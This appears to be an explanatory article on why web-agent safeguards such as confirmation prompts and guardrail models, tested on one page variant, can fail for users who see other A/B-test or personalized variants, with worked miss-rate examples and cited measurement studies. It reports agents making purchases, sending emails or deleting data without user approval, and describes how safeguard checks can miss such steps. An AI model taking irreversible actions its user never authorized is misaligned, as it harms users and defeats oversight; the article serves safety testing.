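# Testing AI agent safeguards on websites that show different visitors different pages

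## Why can a safeguard pass its test on a website and still fail for some users?

A web agent is an AI system that reads pages, clicks and types on websites for a user. Some of its clicks commit the user to something, such as a grocery order or a table booking. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are meant to stop or pause the agent before it takes such a step, and test them before release. But a large website usually has several versions, called variants, running at the same time. One visitor may see a checkout that ends in a review page, while another sees a button that buys at once. A safeguard that works on the variant in the test may work much less well on a variant that some of the agent's users see.

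### Actions that are hard to undo

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document, describes an early web agent that looks at screenshots of a browser and uses a cursor and keyboard to operate buttons, menus and text fields. Most steps in an errand are harmless. An agent buying shoes can search a shop and go to the checkout page without consequence, and only the last click spends money. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result.

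An irreversible action here is one that the user cannot undo, or can undo only with substantial expense or trouble. Examples include sending a message, deleting an account, and making a purchase that is expensive or difficult to cancel, but not adding an item to a cart.

Agents make mistakes of this kind even when no one is attacking them. OpenAI ran Operator with its safeguards removed on 100 prompts that resembled expected use, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to repair or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorized transactions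 or lose data. But Google's help page for its Chrome agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, still lists a purchase without the user's permission among the things that can go wrong.

### What sets a safeguard off

The most common safeguard is to train the agent to ask the user for confirmation before certain actions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained that agent to ask before it finalizes actions that affect the state of the world. For its later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI put the confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, and trained the models to follow it. Testers measure confirmation recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asks first. Whichever method the developer uses, the agent has to recognize that its next click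 needs confirmation, and its main evidence is the page on the screen.

Other developers give the job to a separate model that rates each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Zheng, Liao and colleagues, in *WebGuard*, write this as a function

f(S, A, R) → y

where S is the current state of the webpage, A the proposed action, R a written scheme of risk levels, and y the resulting label: SAFE, LOW or HIGH. S can include the page's HTML code, a screenshot, the address and the accessibility tree (a structured list of the page's elements that browsers also supply to screen readers). If the label passes a threshold that the user has set, the agent pauses and the user approves, rejects or revises the action. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for agents that operate a whole computer. Its guardrail model receives the user's instruction, the state of the interface and the candidate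 action, and when it blocks an action it returns a short reason so that the agent can try again, at most twice. In both designs the page is an input. A different variant means a different S, and possibly a different label for what the user would regard as the same purchase.

Chrome's agent uses a fixed check against a list to decide when to ask for confirmation before opening certain banking or medical sites (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). This check gives the same result for every page variant at the same address, but it offers no protection on an ordinary shop that is missing from the list.

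Required supervision falls somewhere between the two. In OpenAI's watch mode, the agent stops when the user becomes inactive or navigates away. OpenAI turned this mode on for ChatGPT agent in sensitive contexts, such as when the agent was logged into an email or bank account. Supervision helps only if the user notices what the agent is about to click in time to stop it.

Some safeguards that seem independent of the page still partly depend on it. Chrome also has what Parker calls a User Alignment Critic, a second model that checks each proposed action. It sees only metadata about the action, so a malicious page cannot manipulate it directly. But the planning model that proposes the action still reads the page, and the critic mainly checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal, so it would presumably allow a purchase that the user requested but has not yet approved. A flat prohibition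 can also depend on the page. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases and permanent deletions under every permission setting, but if the agent itself has to apply this rule, it must first recognize that a given button makes a purchase.

Recognizing the button may not be enough to prevent an unauthorized purchase either. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes an agent that clicks "checkout" for a purchase the user requested, on a page where the shop has added a warranty to the cart. The click fits the task, but the user never authorized the warranty. The study concerns deceptive interfaces, but the same problem can happen without deception. If an honest shop preselects an option in one variant of a page and leaves it blank in another, the same click has different outcomes.

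### Many versions at one moment

Several ordinary practices of running a website produce simultaneous variants:

- In an A/B test, the operator assigns visitors at random to variants, here called arms, and compares the results. *Squoosh Bench* (2026), an evaluation of simulated shoppers by the company that built them, draws on 318 past tests of this kind.
- A feature flag is a switch in the site's software that turns a function on for some visitors and off for others.
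- In a staged rollout, the operator releases a change to a growing percentage of visitors.
- Personalization alters the page according to what the site knows about the visitor or account, such as a saved payment card.
- Location can change the currency, the payment methods and the legal notices.
- Device matters because a phone and a desktop computer often receive different layouts.

The version of a page that a web agent sees often depends on its user. Google states that auto browse can access the sites its user is signed into when it runs in the user's own browser. Google's assistant Gemini Spark can also work through a new, separate remote browser. The same errand for the same person could therefore lead to different checkouts in the two browsers. An agent's variant mix is the proportions in which its actual users meet the different variants.

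Test results can also vary because a website changes over time, which is easy to confuse with a site showing different visitors different versions at the same time. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark about how websites change, argues against using live sites to study these changes, partly because meaningful changes typically unfold over long periods and a tester would have to repeat the experiment over months or years to observe them. A developer can respond to a redesign by testing again afterwards, but retesting does little about simultaneous versions, because the tester may again see only one of them.

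Test results can also vary because a language model chooses its output partly by chance. The same agent may ask for confirmation on a page and fail to ask on the identical page a minute later. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) lists both the changing internet and the model's randomness as obstacles to exact replication. Its experiments ran every model at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable output, which reduces the randomness but may not eliminate it.

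*PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalized web agents, repeated its evaluation on live websites three times at temperature 0 with two models and four methods, and the standard deviation stayed within 1.4 percentage points. This doesn't show that page variants hardly matter, because repeated runs reveal differences between variants only if they reach different variants. A tester who returns with the same accounts from the same place may well receive the same pages each time. The scores also average over many tasks, up to 2,524 in a round, so a sharp change on a few sites would barely affect them. They also measure how well the agents did their tasks, not whether a safeguard intervened.

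### The average miss rate

The miss rate of a safeguard is the share of irreversible actions that the agent takes without the safeguard stepping in. For a safeguard that works by asking for confirmation, it equals one minus the confirmation recall. Suppose that a website serves a set of variants at a given moment. Write p(v) for the share of the agent's users who meet variant v, with all the shares adding up to 1, and m(v) for the safeguard's miss rate on that variant. The miss rate across all users is then

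M = Σ p(v) · m(v)

with the sum running over every variant. A test on a single variant v0 estimates m(v0) instead. The error that comes from testing only there is

M − m(v0) = Σ p(v) · [m(v) − m(v0)]

This error is zero if the safeguard works equally well on every variant, and small if the variants on which it does worse are rare. It can also be zero by chance, when better and worse variants cancel out. Running the test a thousand times on v0 gives a more precise value for m(v0) but does not bring it closer to M. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) explains that agents are tested on mock websites, cached copies of real sites or the live web. The tester has usually fixed v0 in advance on a mock site or cached copy, while the site's software picks it on the live web.

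In an invented example, a shop is running an A/B test on its checkout. Ninety percent of visitors get a review page, which lists the items and the total above a "Place order" button. The other 10% get a one-click button on the product page that charges their saved card immediately. The agent almost always asks the user before pressing "Place order", but it often mistakes the one-click button for a step towards checkout and presses it without asking.

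| Variant | Share of users, p(v) | Miss rate, m(v) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review page | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| One-click purchase | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| All users | 100% | | 3.9% |

A tester who happens to get the review page reports a miss rate of 1%. The average across users is 3.9%, and most of those misses happen on the page the tester never saw. A tester who got the other page would report 30% and might hold back a product that works well for nine users in ten.

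Many sites use sticky assignment, which means they show the same visitor or account the same arm on every visit, so no individual user faces the average miss rate of 3.9%. An account in the first arm faces a 1% miss rate on each purchase, and an account in the second faces 30%, for as long as the shop's test lasts. Suppose 1,000 accounts each make ten purchases through the agent. On average, the agent will make 390 of those 10,000 purchases without asking, and 300 of the 390 will be on the 100 accounts in the one-click arm. If misses are independent, an account in that arm has a 97% chance of at least one unconfirmed purchase in ten, compared with a little under 10% for an account that gets the review page.

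Zheng and colleagues consider a recall of 95%, which misses one risky action in twenty, intolerable where money or legal commitments are at stake. In the invented shop, the average miss rate of 3.9% would be below that 5%, but a tenth of the accounts would have a miss rate of 30%. Even a correct average would not show this difference, so the miss rate of each variant matters too.

The formula weights each variant by its share of users, which gives the miss rate per action only if users take about equally many irreversible actions on every variant. Those numbers may differ, because a shop tests a one-click button in the hope that people will buy more. If agents in that arm each made twice as many purchases as agents in the other, the arm would account for 2 purchases in 11 instead of 1 in 10, and the miss rate per purchase would rise from 3.9% to about 6.3%. To get a miss rate per action,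 a tester has to set p(v) to each variant's share of the irreversible actions.

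## How does a website decide which version a visitor gets?

Each time someone requests a page, the site's software identifies the visitor, checks which experiments that visitor may enter, assigns an arm in each, and builds the page to match. The shares p(v) result from this process. Only the arm assignment involves chance, and the usual method gives the same identifier the same result every time.

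### One request, step by step

Suppose the invented shop's test covers only signed-in customers with a saved card. When a customer's browser requests a product page, it sends the page's address, the shop's cookies (small pieces of data that the shop stored in the browser earlier), the preferred language, and the user-agent, a line of text that names the browser and operating system. The request also carries an IP address, the network address of the connection, which the shop can look up in a database to estimate the visitor's country and often the city.

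The software then needs an identifier. Most websites use cookies, according to Facebook Research (2016), so one person may get the test version on a phone and the existing version on a laptop. An account number avoids this if the person signs in on both. Some sites randomize whole organizations. *Experiment traffic assignment*, a guide from the feature-flag company LaunchDarkly, says such an experiment gives every user in an organization the same variation. If a site supplies no identifier, flag software from the network services company Cloudflare assigns the visitor at random, and the same visitor may get a different version on the next request.

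Targeting rules then limit an experiment to certain visitors, for example by country, language, device or purchase history. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) mentions experiments at LinkedIn that reach only people with an older version of the mobile app, and reports that 60% of the company's experiments affected less than 10% of active users. A website can also change a page based on a visitor's location or language without running an experiment.

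The software can build the chosen version on the server and send it out complete, or it can leave the change to the browser. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* describes the browser method, as used in a widely sold A/B testing product. The page loads with a short script that checks the address and the audience conditions, picks the variation and runs the code that alters the page. If the script lacks some information about the visitor, it may wait briefly before picking. An agent that takes its screenshot too early could therefore read the original page and click on the altered one. A tester whose browser blocks such scripts will see the original every time.

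### Assignment by hash

A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software joins the experiment's name to the visitor's identifier, hashes the result, and keeps the remainder after division by 100:

bucket = hash(experiment name / visitor ID) mod 100

This gives a bucket from 0 to 99. If the shop wants 10% of eligible customers to get the one-click button, it gives the button to buckets 0 to 9 and the review page to the rest. With invented hash values, three customers might come out like this:

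| Account | Text that the software hashes | Hash value | Bucket | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | checkout/A17 | 2,915,374,203 | 3 | One-click button |
| B52 | checkout/B52 | 871,406,958 | 58 | Review page |
| C09 | checkout/C09 | 3,640,188,515 | 15 | Review page |

The shop puts customer A17 in bucket 3 on every visit, without keeping a list of which version each customer got. Most sites use this method for sticky assignment, which means showing a returning visitor the same version.

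Commercial products differ in how many buckets they use and how they use them. Amplitude (2024), an analytics company, uses 100 buckets to decide whether a visitor enters an experiment at all, then uses the same hash again to choose the variant. Everyone outside the experiment gets a fallback version. Optimizely uses 10,000 buckets in its product for feature experiments. If 40% of traffic enters a test with two equal arms, visitors in buckets 0 to 1,999 get the first arm. LaunchDarkly uses 100,000 buckets, which allows very small arms.

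A visitor keeps getting the same version only while the identifier and the experiment's settings stay the same. A visitor who deletes the cookies gets a new identifier and a new random assignment. Lowering the traffic in a running Optimizely experiment and raising it again can also move existing visitors to other versions. Optimizely's *Ensure consistent user bucketing using a user profile service* explains how to prevent this by storing each visitor's assignment and looking it up on later visits.

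### Many experiments at once

The hashed text includes the experiment's name so that a visitor's bucket in one experiment can't be used to predict their bucket in another. Customer A17, in bucket 3 for the checkout test, might be in bucket 71 for a test of the delivery form. Without such an addition, usually called a salt, the same people would land in the test arm of every experiment, as Spotify explains in its documentation.

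If the delivery test splits visitors evenly, 5% of eligible customers get both the one-click button and the new delivery form (10% × 50%). Each additional independent experiment with two arms doubles the number of possible versions of a site, so ten allow 1,024 versions and thirty allow more than a billion. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, describes billions of possible versions of a product at large technology companies, where one user may be in hundreds of experiments at a time.

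Google needed overlapping experiments early because it wanted to evaluate almost every change that might affect its users, from the interface to the ranking algorithms. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) describes the company's system for running more experiments faster. A common way to organize overlapping experiments is to sort them into layers. *Layers*, by Statsig, another vendor of testing software, defines a layer as a pool of users divided among several experiments so that nobody is in more than one of them. Statsig recommends layers for experiments that touch the same part of a product and could interfere with each other. Experiments in different layers can still overlap.

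The number of page versions a safeguard tester has to cover depends more on how the experiments are divided into layers than on how many experiments there are. Suppose a shop runs three experiments on its checkout, each comparing the current page with one new page. If all three are in one layer, customers can see four versions of the checkout, the current one and the three new ones. If each is in its own layer, they can see eight, including one with all three changes.

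Not every company keeps its experiments separate. Hosseini (2026) writes in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, a LinkedIn paper about overlapping tests whose effects interact, that layering takes coordination and can slow experiments down. The paper focuses on business results, but such interactions could also affect safeguards. An agent might handle a one-click button or a shortened order summary on its own, yet fail to recognize the purchase when both appear on one page.

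### Shares that change: rollouts and bandits

A staged rollout uses the same buckets and moves the cut-off. In LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts*, an operator who raises a feature from 50% to 70% of visitors adds buckets 50,001 to 70,000 to those that already have it, so nobody who had the feature loses it. If the invented shop raises its one-click button from 10% to 30%, customer C09 in bucket 15 switches to the button, while A17 and B52 keep the pages they had.

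Xu and colleagues found that a LinkedIn experiment took four such steps on average to reach everyone, at about six days each. In 2015 the company's staff used over 300 different sequences of percentages. The authors advise moving quickly to an even split, because the variance of a comparison is proportional to

1 / [q(1 − q)]

where q is the share of traffic with the new version. The value is 4 at q = 50% and about 21 at q = 5%, so the small arm gives a much noisier measurement. Operators start small anyway to limit the damage if the change turns out badly. After the launch, LinkedIn sometimes withholds the new version from a small group, such as 5% of users, usually for more than a month. The old page can thus outlive the rollout for a minority.

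Some companies automate the steps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) sets the next percentage as high as this condition allows:

Pr(N · δ ≤ −C | D) ≤ R

The algorithm limits how many users get a new feature, based on the loss the company will tolerate and the probability it accepts of exceeding that loss. Suppose the company will tolerate 1,000 fewer users placing an order, and its accepted probability is 5%. If the data so far show exactly a 5% chance that the share of users who order has dropped by 2 percentage points or more, the feature can go to at most 50,000 users, since 2% of 50,000 is 1,000. The algorithm can raise the share of users with the feature up to 50% or cut it to zero, and a separate calculation governs the final step to 100%.

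A bandit algorithm changes the share of visitors each version gets as results come in. Suppose two checkouts start with half the visitors each, and after 1,000 visitors one has produced 60 purchases and the other 40. An ordinary A/B test would keep the even split until it ended, but a bandit might send 80% of new visitors to the better checkout and keep trying the other on the rest. InfoQ's *A/B Testing* reports that Uber runs bandit experiments and that DoorDash turned to them because its engineers found ordinary A/B tests slow and expensive.

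A bandit can change p(v) from one day to the next without anyone at the shop choosing a new split. The change may also be unwelcome. A bandit that maximizes purchases will show a one-click button more often if the button sells more, and it counts purchases that an agent made by mistake the same as those that a user approved.

### How many experiments companies run

Google reported running more than 17,000 live experiments in its search engine in 2019. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 16,871 experiments and 4,781 launches for 2023, and says experiments usually start with 0.1% of people. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year. Uber says on an undated page that it has over 1,000 running at any given time. Bain's *Can Marketing Experimentation Become Your Superpower*, also undated, gives the same figure for Booking.com.

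Yearly counts of experiments can't be compared directly with counts at a given moment. If each of LinkedIn's 5,000 experiments ran for 24 days, about 330 would have been running at once. Most of those would not have affected any given page. Many experiments change ranking or recommendations but not buttons. Others are unrelated to the visitor. For example, Google Cloud describes experiments on basic system software that run on about 1% of the company's machines.

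A count for a single screen would be more useful to a tester, and Spotify has published one. *Beyond Winning*, a company post from September 2025, reports that more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on Spotify's mobile home screen in the previous year. If each lasted two weeks, an average of 20 were running at once. Spotify can prevent experiments on the same screen from sharing users, so a given user may have been in only one of them at a time. A music app's home screen probably attracts more experiments than a shop's checkout, but shops do experiment there. Larsen and colleagues report that Amazon moved its credit card offers from the homepage to the checkout after a test, and that the change earned it tens of millions of dollars a year.

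Most of these trial versions are later dropped. In the two parts of Spotify that run about 80% of its experiments, only about 12% of experiments show an improvement. A developer who waits for the final version of a page before testing an agent will therefore miss many versions that users saw in the meantime.

### How sites treat automated visitors

A web agent may not get the page its user would. A site may recognize the agent by its user-agent, a data-centre IP address, or how it moves the pointer and types. An agent that works in the user's own browser, as Google's auto browse can, is harder to detect because it uses the user's cookies and home connection. An agent in a remote browser has neither unless its operator supplies them.

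A/B tests are meant to measure how people respond, so operators have a good reason to exclude automated visitors from the results. They can use a targeting rule to keep an agent out of the experiment, so that it always gets the default page. Or they can let the agent in and delete its data afterwards, in which case it could get any of the versions being tested. A tester who has seen only the default page cannot tell which method the site uses.

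The best-documented rules concern search crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for a search engine. Google forbids sites from showing one set of pages to its crawler, Googlebot, and another to humans. It calls this cloaking and may demote the site in search results or remove it. Search Engine Land's *Google’s SEO Guide On A/B & Multivariate Testing* quotes an earlier version of Google's advice, which was not to choose a test variant by user-agent. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Needs A/B Testing Guidelines* (2018) reports that Google's John Mueller advised sites that year to treat Googlebot like any other group of users in the test.

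Even a site that follows these rules may show Googlebot only one version of the page. The crawler generally doesn't support cookies, so in a cookie-based test it gets whatever the site serves to browsers that refuse them. A test browser that rejects cookies would have the same problem.

Google also warns sites against running an experiment for longer than necessary, which might limit how long variants can coexist. Search Engine Journal reported in 2026, however, that Mueller seemed to contradict this warning when asked about long tests. Google's current rule on cloaking is about showing Googlebot and humans different pages, and it does not mention agents that run errands for a user. A lower ranking in Google's results would also be an odd penalty for a shop that gave such agents their own checkout.

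Some sites now openly offer AI agents a separate version. In 2026, Statsig and Amplitude tell agents on their documentation pages that they can get a page as plain structured text by adding ".md" to its address or sending a particular header with the request. With the header method, two visitors can get different content at the same address. Both companies also provide an index for agents in a file called llms.txt. Google's *Latest documentation updates* clarified in June 2026 that such files neither help nor harm a site in Google Search. Statsig and Amplitude use these methods for documentation, but a shop could do the same for its product pages. An agent that requested the text version would then not see the buttons its developer had tested it on.

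A site can also show a suspected bot a challenge, such as a picture puzzle, instead of the page. This can distort a test as well as interrupt it. If a shop challenges only visitors who reach the one-click button, and the tester discards every run that ended in a challenge, the remaining runs will all come from the review page.

With signed identification, the agent's operator chooses to make the agent recognizable. The operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The site can reliably tell whose agent is visiting by checking the signature against the public key, whereas anyone can copy a user-agent. It can then let the agent past its challenges, exclude it from experiments or send it to a separate page. So if a product signs its requests and the test version doesn't, the two may receive different pages from the same site.

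### What a tester's own setup selects

When an experiment assigns versions by account, each account is randomly assigned once, however many runs the tester makes on it. In the invented shop, there is therefore a 90% chance that fifty runs on one account all show the review page. With fifty separate accounts, that chance falls to about 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50). But if the site randomizes by organization, separate accounts that all belong to the tester's company will still get the same version.

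A fresh browser profile, with no cookies or history, gets a new assignment in every experiment that assigns visitors by cookie. If the tester signs in to the same account as before, assignments based on the account stay the same. A tester who does not sign in will not see some variants. For example, the one-click button appears only for customers with a saved card, so a tester using only fresh profiles without accounts would never see it. The agent's actual users may well have saved cards at the shops where they buy most often.

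Location also limits which versions a visitor can get. Runs that start in parallel from one data centre share a region, and usually a range of IP addresses that the site can recognize. They can get different versions, but only in experiments open to that region. Setting the browser's language to German does not change its IP address, and it may produce German text with dollar prices, a combination that few of the agent's users will see. Similarly, a desktop browser will not get a version that the site reserves for phones.

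Reusing an account helps the tester measure how much the agent's own behaviour varies, because the page usually stays the same. But the page can still change during the test if a rollout expands to include the account's bucket or the operator reconfigures the experiment. A tester who records only whether the agent asked for confirmation might then attribute a difference between runs to the model's randomness, when the agent had been shown a different page.

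## How much do pages differ between visitors at the same moment?

Published studies have found small differences in what visitors see on most sites and large differences on a few. Researchers have compared search results, hotel lists, grocery prices and hidden tracking code. None of the studies below compared the pages where visitors place orders, so they give only indirect evidence about the pages where safeguards matter most.

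### Comparing identical visitors

Two people who search for the same hotel may get different lists because the site treats them differently. The lists may also differ because of noise, such as a room selling out between the two requests or the requests reaching data centres with slightly different stock records. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues measured noise by setting up browsers that differed in one feature, such as whether the user had logged in, and adding a duplicate of one of them to each experiment. The duplicate and the original sent the same requests at the same time, so any difference between their pages was noise.

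For a real user, the calculation is

excess difference = D(user, control 1) − D(control 1, control 2)

where D is the share of results that differ between two pages, and the two controls are identical fresh browsers. In an invented case, a user's results differ from the first control's in 17% of places, and the controls differ from each other in 5%. That leaves 12 percentage points, which the authors would attribute to personalization. The figure is a rate across many searches. For any single changed result, nobody can tell whether personalization or noise caused it.

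The researchers also tried to keep the noise low. They sent requests from neighbouring network addresses, all to one fixed Google address so that they reached the same data centre. They waited 11 minutes between searches because a search could affect the next one for about ten minutes. For example, someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for a clothing chain got results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. Similarly, if a tester runs several errands in one browser session, the first errand could change the pages shown in the second.

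In autumn 2012, 200 Americans with Google accounts each ran 80 searches through a proxy that researchers had set up to repeat every query from two fresh accounts. On average, 11.7% of results differed beyond the noise, measured as the differences between the two fresh accounts. The researchers call this a lower bound, because Google switched off some personalization for the unencrypted connection that the proxy needed. They then used their own accounts to vary one feature at a time. Logging in and location had a measurable effect, but the browser, the operating system, the age and gender on the account, and a week of search history did not. Location usually changed only about one result on a page of ten.

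In that study, nine of 22 machines in Amazon's data centre in northern Virginia received results with British links, and the other 13 did not. The researchers suspected an error in a database that maps network addresses to places. A tester who rents machines in a single American data centre may therefore appear to websites to be visiting from two countries without knowing it.

Google says it personalizes very little. Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'* describes how DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, compared Google results in private and ordinary browser windows. Danny Sullivan, who speaks for Google on search, replied that results can differ but "usually for non-personalized reasons", and named location, language, platform and sometimes time. This mostly fits what Hannak and colleagues measured, since location was one of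 the two factors they found to affect results. The dispute is partly about what counts as personalization. For a safeguard test, it makes no difference whether users in Germany get a different page because of their history or their location.

### When the noise is an A/B test

The twin method treats A/B tests as noise, which is a drawback for testing safeguards. Two identical browsers with separate cookies can be assigned to different arms of a test, and the calculation then subtracts the resulting difference. This suits researchers who want to know whether a site treats people differently because of who they are. Someone testing a safeguard wants to keep that difference, so the gap between the twins is worth reporting separately, although it also includes changes in stock and inconsistencies between data centres.

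Sticky assignment can also make an A/B test look like personalization. Suppose a researcher sends three browsers to the invented shop, which gives 10% of eligible customers the one-click button. Two of the browsers are twins and the third differs in one feature that the shop ignores. The chance that the twins match and the third gets a different page is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

Using more twin browsers, or a browser that gets a new identity on each visit, would expose the mistake, but more visits with the same browsers would not.

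*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, by Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, describes this problem on the travel site Expedia in the spring of 2014. The control browser and its twin never got matching hotel lists, yet browsers with different settings sometimes matched perfectly, day after day. The researchers suspected that Expedia was sorting visitors at random by cookie, so they looked at a browser that deleted its cookies after every search. Its results switched between three versions. About 62% of its pages matched the first, 21% the second and 9% the third, while 7% matched none.

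With those shares, two new visitors would get the same one of the three versions only about 44% of the time (0.62² + 0.21² + 0.09²). More than 60% of the results shown to the smallest group differed from those shown to the others, and the two larger groups saw more expensive hotels near the top. The price of a given hotel was the same in each version. The shares also changed over time. The third version seemed to disappear for several days in April, and later that month existing accounts moved to different groups. Expedia confirmed that it ran extensive A/B tests.

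### Sixteen shops and travel sites

Expedia and its sister site Hotels.com, which behaved the same way, were unusual among the 16 sites in that study. The researchers recruited 300 people, 100 each for retail, hotels and rental cars. Each person's browser ran 20 searches per site while two cookie-free control browsers ran the same searches. On most sites, prices differed for fewer than 0.5% of products. The researchers still found differences beyond noise on four of the ten retailers and five of the six travel sites, and some were large. One person got a price of $633 for a hotel while both control browsers got $565.

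They then used artificial accounts to look for the causes. They varied the operating system, the browser, whether the visitor had logged in, and what the account had clicked on or booked before. This produced over 360 graphs, most of which showed no effect. None of the features affected rental cars. The exceptions were these:

| Site | What separated the visitors | What differed in the search results |
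|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets | Logging in | About 5% of hotels had another price, on average $12 lower |
| Travelocity | Using Safari on an Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels were around $15 cheaper |
| Priceline | Having clicked on or booked cheap rooms | Slightly different hotels in a very different order |
| Home Depot | Using a mobile browser | On most days, almost no products in common with a desktop browser |
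| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random assignment | Different hotels in a different order |

A web agent in a desktop browser and a person on a phone would thus have seen almost entirely different search results at Home Depot. The site also sent differently structured HTML to desktop browsers, iPhones and Android phones, which matters for a safeguard that reads the HTML.

Hannak and colleagues acknowledge that they could find differences only for the features they tested, and that they held location constant by sending all requests from Boston. Real users at Sears and Newegg got results that none of the tested features could explain. An earlier study, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), found prices that varied between locations at both well-known and obscure shops. In its three-month trial, shoppers used a browser extension to flag products with suspicious prices.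 Hannak and colleagues object that this study lacked duplicate controls, so it could not fully separate deliberate differences from noise.

### Differences below the surface

Parts of a page that a shopper never sees can vary more than the products do. Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies*, visited about 4.5 million pages on 8,883 popular sites with 24 setups. The setups combined Chrome or Firefox, a visible or hidden browser window, one of three world regions, and scripted user interaction or none. To compare the trackers that two setups met on the same page, they used the Jaccard index,

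J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If one browser meets trackers a, b and c, and another meets b, c and d, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

The average similarity index for a page's trackers was 0.59 between Chrome and Firefox and 0.62 between regions, so the trackers changed substantially with the setup. The rules on where a browser may load a page's code from hardly changed, with an index of about 0.97.

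We can't infer from these numbers how much checkout pages differ between visitors. Advertising changes from one visit to the next anyway, and the study didn't run any of its 24 setups in duplicate to measure that variation. Visits to the same subpage were also about three minutes apart on average. When the researchers repeated one measurement daily for twelve days, the number of tracking requests varied by up to 27%. The study is better evidence that testers should record the browser and region they use. Of the 117 security and privacy papers that Demir and colleagues surveyed, 71.8% omitted where their visits came from.

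### The same groceries at five prices

The studies of search and shopping above are more than ten years old. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, an American economic think tank, and two partner organizations tested prices on Instacart, a service for ordering groceries from local stores. Their report, *Same Cart, Different Price*, covers five tests with 437 volunteers from across the country. The stores were two Targets and three Safeways in Seattle, Saint Paul, Washington, D.C., and North Canton, Ohio. Most volunteers joined a video call, where researchers helped them enter the store's address and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and stopped before buying.

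The researchers accepted 193 submissions, or 44%. Some of the other volunteers didn't want an Instacart account or had trouble with the screenshots. Others picked the wrong package size or the wrong store. These problems have no obvious connection to the prices people saw, so the exclusions probably did not create the differences. But the exclusions left only about 39 people in each test, few enough to miss a price that only 1% of shoppers get.

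About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Cart totals varied less, by about 7% on average, since a shopper who paid more for one item might pay less for another.

The study had no twins in the sense of Hannak and colleagues, but groups of shoppers who had the same price for every item can serve as a substitute. At the Saint Paul Target, seven such groups covered all but 3% of the shoppers. About a quarter of the shoppers had the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% had the highest, $86.78. Random glitches or prices that changed during the hour would be unlikely to give several people the same complete list, but an experiment with sticky assignment would do so. One of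 the five tests took place in a single conference room and showed the same pattern, so the shoppers' locations can't be the main explanation.

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to its price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The volunteers' data fit that claim. Their age, race, gender, income and earlier use of Instacart were not statistically significant predictors of their prices, although a sample of this size could miss a weak effect, and the researchers did not collect shopping history at the Safeway stores. Instacart also said that most customers see the standard price and that only ten retail partners ran such tests.

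Target was not one of those partners. It told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large the charge should be. A developer would not have learned about this test by asking Target about its experiments.

Some variants changed only the presentation. Every shopper at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59. An agent would pay the same in each case, though a bigger apparent discount might influence which product it chose. The cart totals matter more directly to a safeguard. At the Seattle Safeway, the same cart cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, so an agent that had to ask its user before spending more than $120 would have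 asked only the shoppers whose total was $123.93.

Instacart ended its item price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and would not say how many customers they had affected. Carts on Instacart can still differ because stores and food brands may continue to test promotions and discounts on customers there, according to *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* by Consumer Reports, a partner in the study.

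### Reading a site's list of experiments

All these researchers had to infer the experiments from the pages that visitors received. Outsiders could once read the experiments directly on sites that used Optimizely, because the script that ran in the visitor's browser named the site's experiments, their variations and their target audiences. Reisman, in *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, collected these scripts during a January 2016 crawl that he and his colleagues at Princeton made of the 100,000 most popular websites.

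He found Optimizely on 3,306 sites, with around 51,471 experiments in total. He gives the average as about 15.2 experiments per site (the totals work out at 15.6) and about 2.4 variations per experiment. If a site ran 15 such experiments independently and everyone was eligible for all of them, the number of possible combinations would be

2.4¹⁵ ≈ 505,000

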